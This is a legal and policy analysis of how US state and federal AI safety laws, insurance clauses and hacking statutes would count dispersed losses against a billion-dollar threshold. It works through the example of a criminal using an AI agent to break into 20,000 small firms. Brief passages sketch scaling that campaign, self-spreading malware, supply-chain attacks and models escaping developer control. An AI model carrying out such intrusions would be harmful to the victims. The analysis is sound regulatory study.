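A business may close within the period and keep losing income long afterwards. England's Court of Appeal considered this in *UnipolSai v Covéa* (2024), a case about nurseries that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic and a contract with a 168-hour clause. The court held that each nursery's loss occurred when the closure first affected it, so income lost after the week ended still counted. Under a similar clause, the time limit would apply only to the start of each victim's loss. If hackers shut down a factory on the first day, the income it lost over all five weeks of an outage could count.

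Cyber policies for individual businesses commonly treat losses from the same, related or continuing acts as a single claim. Like the SEC's rule, this combines incidents that affect one company. If an intruder returns to a firm three times through the same flaw, the firm may pay one deductible instead of three, but its policy does not count other firms' losses.

Some insurers consider whether an incident also affected others, mostly to limit their own exposure to many claims at once. In 2021 Chubb introduced terms for "widespread events", which affect parties beyond the policyholder and those connected with it, such as an attack on software that many companies use. Chubb can apply a separate limit, deductible and policyholder's share of the loss to these events. A small firm could have less cover because many others were hit, although Chubb would still calculate each firm's loss separately.

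### The small-firm campaign under each rule

The table applies only each rule's counting test to the campaign, not the rule's other conditions, such as a terrorist motive under TRIA. The insurance rows assume that a single contract, most likely reinsurance, covers losses from many of the firms.

| Rule | Whose losses count together | Period | Required link | Would the $1.2 billion count together? |
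|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC disclosure rule | One company's | No fixed period | Related occurrences | No |
| NIS2 regulation | One company's | Six months | Same apparent root cause | No |
| DORA regulation | One financial firm's | Six months | Same apparent root cause | No |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, federal cases | All victims' | One year | Related course of conduct | Yes, very likely |
| California grand theft | All victims' | No fixed period | One intention, impulse and plan | Probably, for stolen property |
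| TRIA, test for one act | All insured victims' | No fixed period | One act | Only the insured part, and only if the campaign is one act |
| TRIA, annual test | All insured victims' | Calendar year | Certification of each act | Only the insured part, and only if the campaign is one act |
| Insurance, one event | Everyone's under the contract | Set by the contract | Unity of time, place, cause and intent | Probably not |
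| Insurance, one originating cause | Everyone's under the contract | Set by the contract | A common cause | Probably, for covered losses |
| Insurance, 168-hour clause | Everyone's under the contract | One week | One event | No; about $31 million a week |
| Cyber policy for one business | One policyholder's | Usually the policy period | Same, related or continuing acts | No |

The SEC and EU rules require the victim to report, and a victim can hardly be expected to know what other victims have lost. Hacking and theft laws can add together the losses one offender causes to different victims. SB 53 requires the developer to report. The developer's view across many targets is closer to a prosecutor's than a victim's, but it can't demand loss records as a prosecutor can.

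The link that a rule requires between incidents also affects how quickly anyone can apply it. To show one plan or a related course of conduct, an investigator needs good evidence that the same people were behind the attacks. Gathering it can take months when the attackers have used stolen accounts or several models. A shared software flaw is often easier to identify, but it may connect crimes by unrelated gangs.

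## Arguments for and against a single-incident threshold

Whether a law should add up losses from separate attacks depends partly on what happens when the total passes the threshold. If a company only has to file a report, overcounting wastes some staff time. But overcounting can do serious harm if the government can then switch off a model or victims lose the right to sue.

### What the threshold sets off

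In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold governs disclosure and reporting. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these laws, and victims cannot sue under them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Filing an unnecessary report is a small burden for a developer, but without a needed report, officials may not notice a pattern that no single victim can see.

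The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, goes much further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, and its five original cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

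For reporting, the dollar total matters somewhat less in the federal bill than in the state laws, because developers would have to report any loss of control of a model and any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. But when an agent robs small firms on a criminal's instructions, no one has lost control of it, so the thefts would still need to qualify as a catastrophic risk to be reportable.

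The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the text from the US House of Representatives defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. The procedure has several stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
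2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has the burden of justifying the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and sooner if the Secretary decides the hearing early or issues a final order.
4. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
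5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order can apply only to particular users, purposes or means of access, rather than shutting down the whole model.

The counting rule would determine whether the Secretary could use this power against the nine-month campaign that cost 20,000 small firms $1.2 billion. After three months, the losses would total $400 million. If the campaign is one incident, the Secretary could project the losses, find that a billion-dollar loss was impending, and order the developer to cut off the agent. If each break-in is a separate incident, the Secretary could not act under the section, even after the ninth month. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's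 office describes the section as the exclusive means for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds. Officials worried about dispersed losses would need authority from some other law.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, uses the threshold to limit when a federal court may block a model at the Commerce Department's request. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It must also come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft probably counts one incident at a time, because the policy framework behind it (Anthropic, 2026) recommends a definition in line with SB 53's.

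The threshold would have had the opposite effect in Illinois SB 3444, a bill to protect developers from liability. A frontier developer would not have been liable for harms that caused more than $1 billion in property damage, or that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

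Counting dispersed losses together would have widened that shield from liability. If the $1.2 billion campaign counted as one event, all 20,000 firms could have lost their claims against the developer, whereas if each break-in counted separately, each firm could still have sued but would have had to prove that the model caused its loss. The developer would therefore have had good reason to argue that the campaign was a single event, while under SB 53 it benefits from arguing that there were 20,000.

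| Measure | What the threshold governs | Effect of a wider count | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Risk assessments and incident reports | More to assess and report | California's in force; New York's and Illinois's start on January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, plus emergency orders | More reports and more power to suspend models | Introduced in July; not law |
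| Anthropic's draft | Court orders blocking a model | More cases in which a court could act | A draft that Anthropic has promised to revise |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protection from liability | More victims unable to sue | Experts expected it to fail; the law Illinois enacted in July was a different bill, SB 315 |

### Who has taken a side

Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce have made the clearest public argument about the counting rule, complaining in 2025 that the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would vastly expand SB 53. Others support the rule less directly. Anthropic recommends SB 53's definition, and MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the framework common to the three state laws as the basis for a national standard. Franklin praises the FRONTIER Act's "targeted approach", but he is referring to how few companies it covers.

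The critics have also mostly addressed related questions rather than how losses should be counted. The Future of Life Institute wanted California to drop the dollar threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, which would have made the counting rule irrelevant to those harms. Singer and Phillips-Robins called the reporting threshold high but did not propose a different way to add up losses.

Anthropic's draft drew fierce criticism, but mainly of provisions unrelated to how losses are counted. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft has no licensing for outside evaluators, makes a dangerous model very hard to block, and overrides state laws without letting the Commerce Department set stronger standards later. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding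 audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that a court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it available.

Anthropic has since retreated on some points. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what the company wants in law. On December 7, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei conceded that the text should not have looked like a complete bill and that its pre-emption clause was too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Neither man mentioned the counting rule in these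 accounts.

### The case for counting one incident

A single-incident rule is quick to apply in most cases. A developer that learns of a break-in at one dental practice knows immediately that the loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. If the law also counted "related" losses, the developer would have to find out who else the same criminals had attacked, and keep checking as new victims came forward.

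The single-incident rule is much less clear for a campaign like the one against the small firms, because the laws do not define "incident". But a broader rule would also need a boundary, and in many more cases.

Supporters can also argue that the law should concentrate on extreme events. The committee that examined SB 53 wanted to capture only the most dire situations. A company's risk team and a small state office also have limited time. Losses reported to the FBI rose about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025, and some of that increase would have happened without AI. If ordinary crime could trigger the law, developers would file reports every year whether or not their models had become more dangerous.

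This is a good argument against adding up all crime involving a model, but a weaker one against combining thefts by one group using one agent and one software flaw. Campaigns on that scale are rare enough that reporting them would not overwhelm anyone.

Other laws already deal with smaller harms. Federal hacking law and California's theft law each let prosecutors combine losses, and victims may be able to sue. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable laws in place, and Anthropic's framework says compliance with federal rules should not give developers immunity from state claims. But hacking and theft laws mainly punish criminals after the fact, and do not require a developer to find out whether its next model could run a campaign that causes many small losses.

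States might also be unable to fill that gap later. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new duties on developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". That phrase is not limited to catastrophes, so the ban would probably cover a state law requiring reports of dispersed losses. The bill's ban on state disclosure rules is narrower. It applies only to information related to catastrophic risks, so a state might still be able to require developers to publish what they know about smaller, widespread harms.

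The best argument for a narrow count is that it limits emergency powers. If the Secretary could add together every fraud committed with a model, almost any widely used model might qualify for suspension. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch", so selective enforcement is a plausible concern. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, which could take up to 45 days.

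The bill has some protection against abuse even without a single-incident rule. The risk must be present or impending, and the Secretary can target an order at the accounts or uses creating it. A legislature could also keep a narrow count for emergency orders and use a wider one for reports. The argument about emergency powers is not a reason to reject a wider count in the state laws, because those laws give nobody the power to suspend a model.

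### The case against

If AI mainly increases the number of attacks, a single-incident threshold will miss most of the added harm. In the earlier worked example, doubling the number of attacks added $15 billion a year in expected losses, but the average wait for a billion-dollar attack was still about 14 years. Anthropic's analysis of misuse suggests that growth in attacks should come mainly from targets that weren't previously worth attacking.

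Defenders of the rule can reply that the law covers foreseeable risks, and a model that can run thousands of intrusions may already pose the risk of one enormous incident. At the pace in the example, the agent breaks into about 73 firms a day. To hit all 20,000 in one weekend, the criminals would need to run roughly 137 times as many copies at once, but the model would need no new skill. They could also tell it to write self-spreading malware like NotPetya, or to attack a supplier that thousands of firms share. A developer that tests properly for these scenarios would find the dangerous capability without adding up any small losses.

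That reply works well for hacking but much less well for fraud, which accounts for 85 percent of the losses reported to the FBI. A model could win the trust of lonely people and persuade them to buy fake investments in thousands of separate conversations, but the same ability seems unlikely to produce a single billion-dollar incident. A model that can break into poorly defended small businesses might also still be unable to break into a bank or a cloud provider.

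The reply also applies only to assessments made in advance. Once the campaign has begun, a developer has to decide whether to report what happened, and it can't decide that from what the model might have done over a weekend.

A second objection is that officials or developers can divide the losses from one cause into many incidents, each below the threshold. Developers have an interest in reading "incident" narrowly, and they make the first decision about whether to report. Criminals have no reason to spread out their attacks to avoid a reporting rule that doesn't apply to them.

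A regulator could reduce this problem without changing the statute. New York's Department of Financial Services, for example, could issue a rule explaining when attacks through one flaw count as one incident. But a court might find that the rule stretched the word "single" too far, especially because California deleted "course of conduct" from the text that New York copied.

The third objection is that nobody is required to add up the losses. Supporters of a single-incident threshold can fairly answer that a wider counting rule would make the total harder to calculate, because someone would have to collect figures from 20,000 companies instead of one.

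The lack of a total for dispersed losses is better treated as a problem separate from the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security require additional information in incident reports, which could include the number of victims and an estimated range of losses. The Under Secretary could then compare reports from several developers, although the bill does not require adding up the reported losses.

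The FRONTIER Act also raises a problem that the state laws do not. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside assessor to judge whether it had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Small benefits appear to count in full, while small losses do not count as catastrophic risk. Suppose a model saves 100 million people $50 each and helps criminals take $5,000 each from a million victims. Both amounts come to $5 billion, but under a single-incident rule only the savings would clearly count. An assessor might subtract the fraud when estimating the benefits, but the bill does not require it.

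### Four alternatives applied to the small-firm campaign

A legislature could restore the wording that California abandoned and count losses from related incidents or one course of conduct together. The campaign against the small firms would then qualify after about seven and a half months, when its total losses passed $1 billion. The main administrative difficulty would be proving that the same group was responsible. The rule could also be too broad, since every theft by a gang that used similar methods for several years might be added together. If a judge read "related" as strictly as the English courts did in the insurance cases, the rule could exclude losses it was meant to count. A good draft would therefore define "related" and limit the period over which losses can be combined.

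Under a yearly total, a developer would count all the losses to which its model had materially contributed in a year. No one would need to decide where an incident began or ended, or whether several gangs were connected. The period should be any 12 consecutive months rather than a calendar year. If the campaign began in August, a calendar-year rule would put $667 million in the first year and $533 million in the second, and neither amount would reach the threshold.

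A yearly total would produce the most false alarms. If crimes in which victims notice AI cost $5 billion to $9 billion a year, as estimated earlier, a model used in a fifth of them would be associated with losses of $1 billion to $1.8 billion, even though it might simply be more popular than other models and no more dangerous. The rule would also be the most expensive to run, because someone would need to estimate the model's part in very many unconnected crimes.

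A **common-cause rule** would combine losses from the same software flaw, stolen credential or failed supplier, much as the EU combines one company's recurring incidents. Insurers already group claims this way, so some of the methods exist. The rule's effect would depend heavily on the period it covers. The campaign would reach only $800 million under the EU's six-month limit but would qualify under a 12-month limit.

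The rule would miss a gang that used many different flaws. If the gang spread its break-ins evenly across a dozen flaws, each would account for only $100 million. The rule would also miss most fraud, since schemes such as romance scams do not usually depend on a software flaw. Investigators would still have to identify attackers. Suppose one gang used a frontier model to steal $700 million through a flaw, while another stole $500 million through the same flaw without AI. The flaw caused $1.2 billion in losses, but only the first gang's $700 million should count against the model, so investigators would have to work out which gang had attacked each firm.

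A capability trigger would apply before any loss occurred. For example, a developer might have to publish an assessment if its model could break into a set share of realistic small-business networks without human help. This would avoid the Future of Life Institute's objection that a developer cannot reliably turn test results into dollar amounts. Anthropic's framework makes a related suggestion, that a capability threshold may eventually be useful for deciding which models the law covers, but this would not replace the damage threshold.

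A test-based trigger would require good tests that are updated as models improve. It would also cover models that defenders use to find their own weaknesses, and models whose safeguards stop nearly all misuse. Meeting the trigger would therefore be an acceptable reason to require a published assessment, but a poor reason to suspend a model.

A victim-count trigger would suit incident reports better. If developers had to report any campaign in which their model helped attack at least 1,000 victims, the small-firm campaign would qualify after about two weeks, when losses were around $60 million. Counting victims is also more practical than measuring losses. In the misuse cases described earlier, Anthropic could often give the number of victims or targets, but it had no measured loss for any of them.

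Such a rule would include some trivial cases, such as unwanted advertising software on 1,000 computers. Requiring a serious harm, such as theft, extortion or the loss of important data, would exclude many of them. The rule would miss a disaster at one large company, so it would have to supplement the billion-dollar threshold. It would also depend on the developer seeing the attacks, which is impossible when criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers.

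| Rule | When the campaign would qualify | Main false alarms | Cost to administer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single incident, each break-in separate | Never | Few | Low |
| Single incident, campaign counted as one | 7.5 months | Few | High, because someone must total the losses |
| Related incidents | 7.5 months | Long series of loosely linked crimes | High |
| Any 12-month total | 7.5 months, or earlier with other crimes included | Popular models | Very high |
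| Common cause, six-month limit | Never | Unconnected gangs using one flaw | Fairly high |
| Common cause, 12-month limit | 7.5 months | Unconnected gangs using one flaw | Fairly high |
| Capability test | Before it begins | Well-protected models and defensive uses | Moderate |
| 1,000 victims | About two weeks | Widespread but minor offences | Low when the developer can see the attacks |

These times apply only if somebody knows of each loss as it happens. In practice, the dollar-based rules would take effect later, perhaps after the campaign had ended. Changing the counting rule would therefore provide fairly little early warning unless the law also moved away from dollar totals.

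To cover campaigns that a human directs, a legislature would also have to change SB 53's cyberattack clause, whichever alternative it chose.

### Inflation and revision of the sums

A fixed threshold becomes easier to reach as prices rise. With inflation of 3 percent a year, the average loss of $60,000 in the example would be about $80,600 after ten years. About 12,400 break-ins would then exceed $1 billion if counted together, compared with 16,667 today. Inflation therefore slowly widens a disclosure law, and would have widened the liability shield in SB 3444.

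Inflation raises losses too slowly for dispersed break-ins to reach the threshold if each is counted separately. After a century of 3 percent annual inflation, the average break-in would cost about $1.15 million, still a tiny fraction of the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the cut-offs for computing power, revenue and AI spending, and would require a review at least every two years. Inflation is one of the factors to consider. This power does not cover the billion-dollar damage figure, so only Congress could change it. The Under Secretary also could not lower any of the cut-offs, even if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

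State legislatures would have to change the damage thresholds in their own laws. California's yearly review of definitions does not have to cover the threshold, and New York's regulator would need very clear authority to replace a number written into the statute.

Anthropic's framework adjusts its $500 million revenue cut-off for inflation and calls for a yearly review of which developers the law covers, but it proposes no adjustment to the damage threshold. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act with its current pre-emption clause, a state that revised its own damage threshold might be unable to enforce any new duties that resulted.
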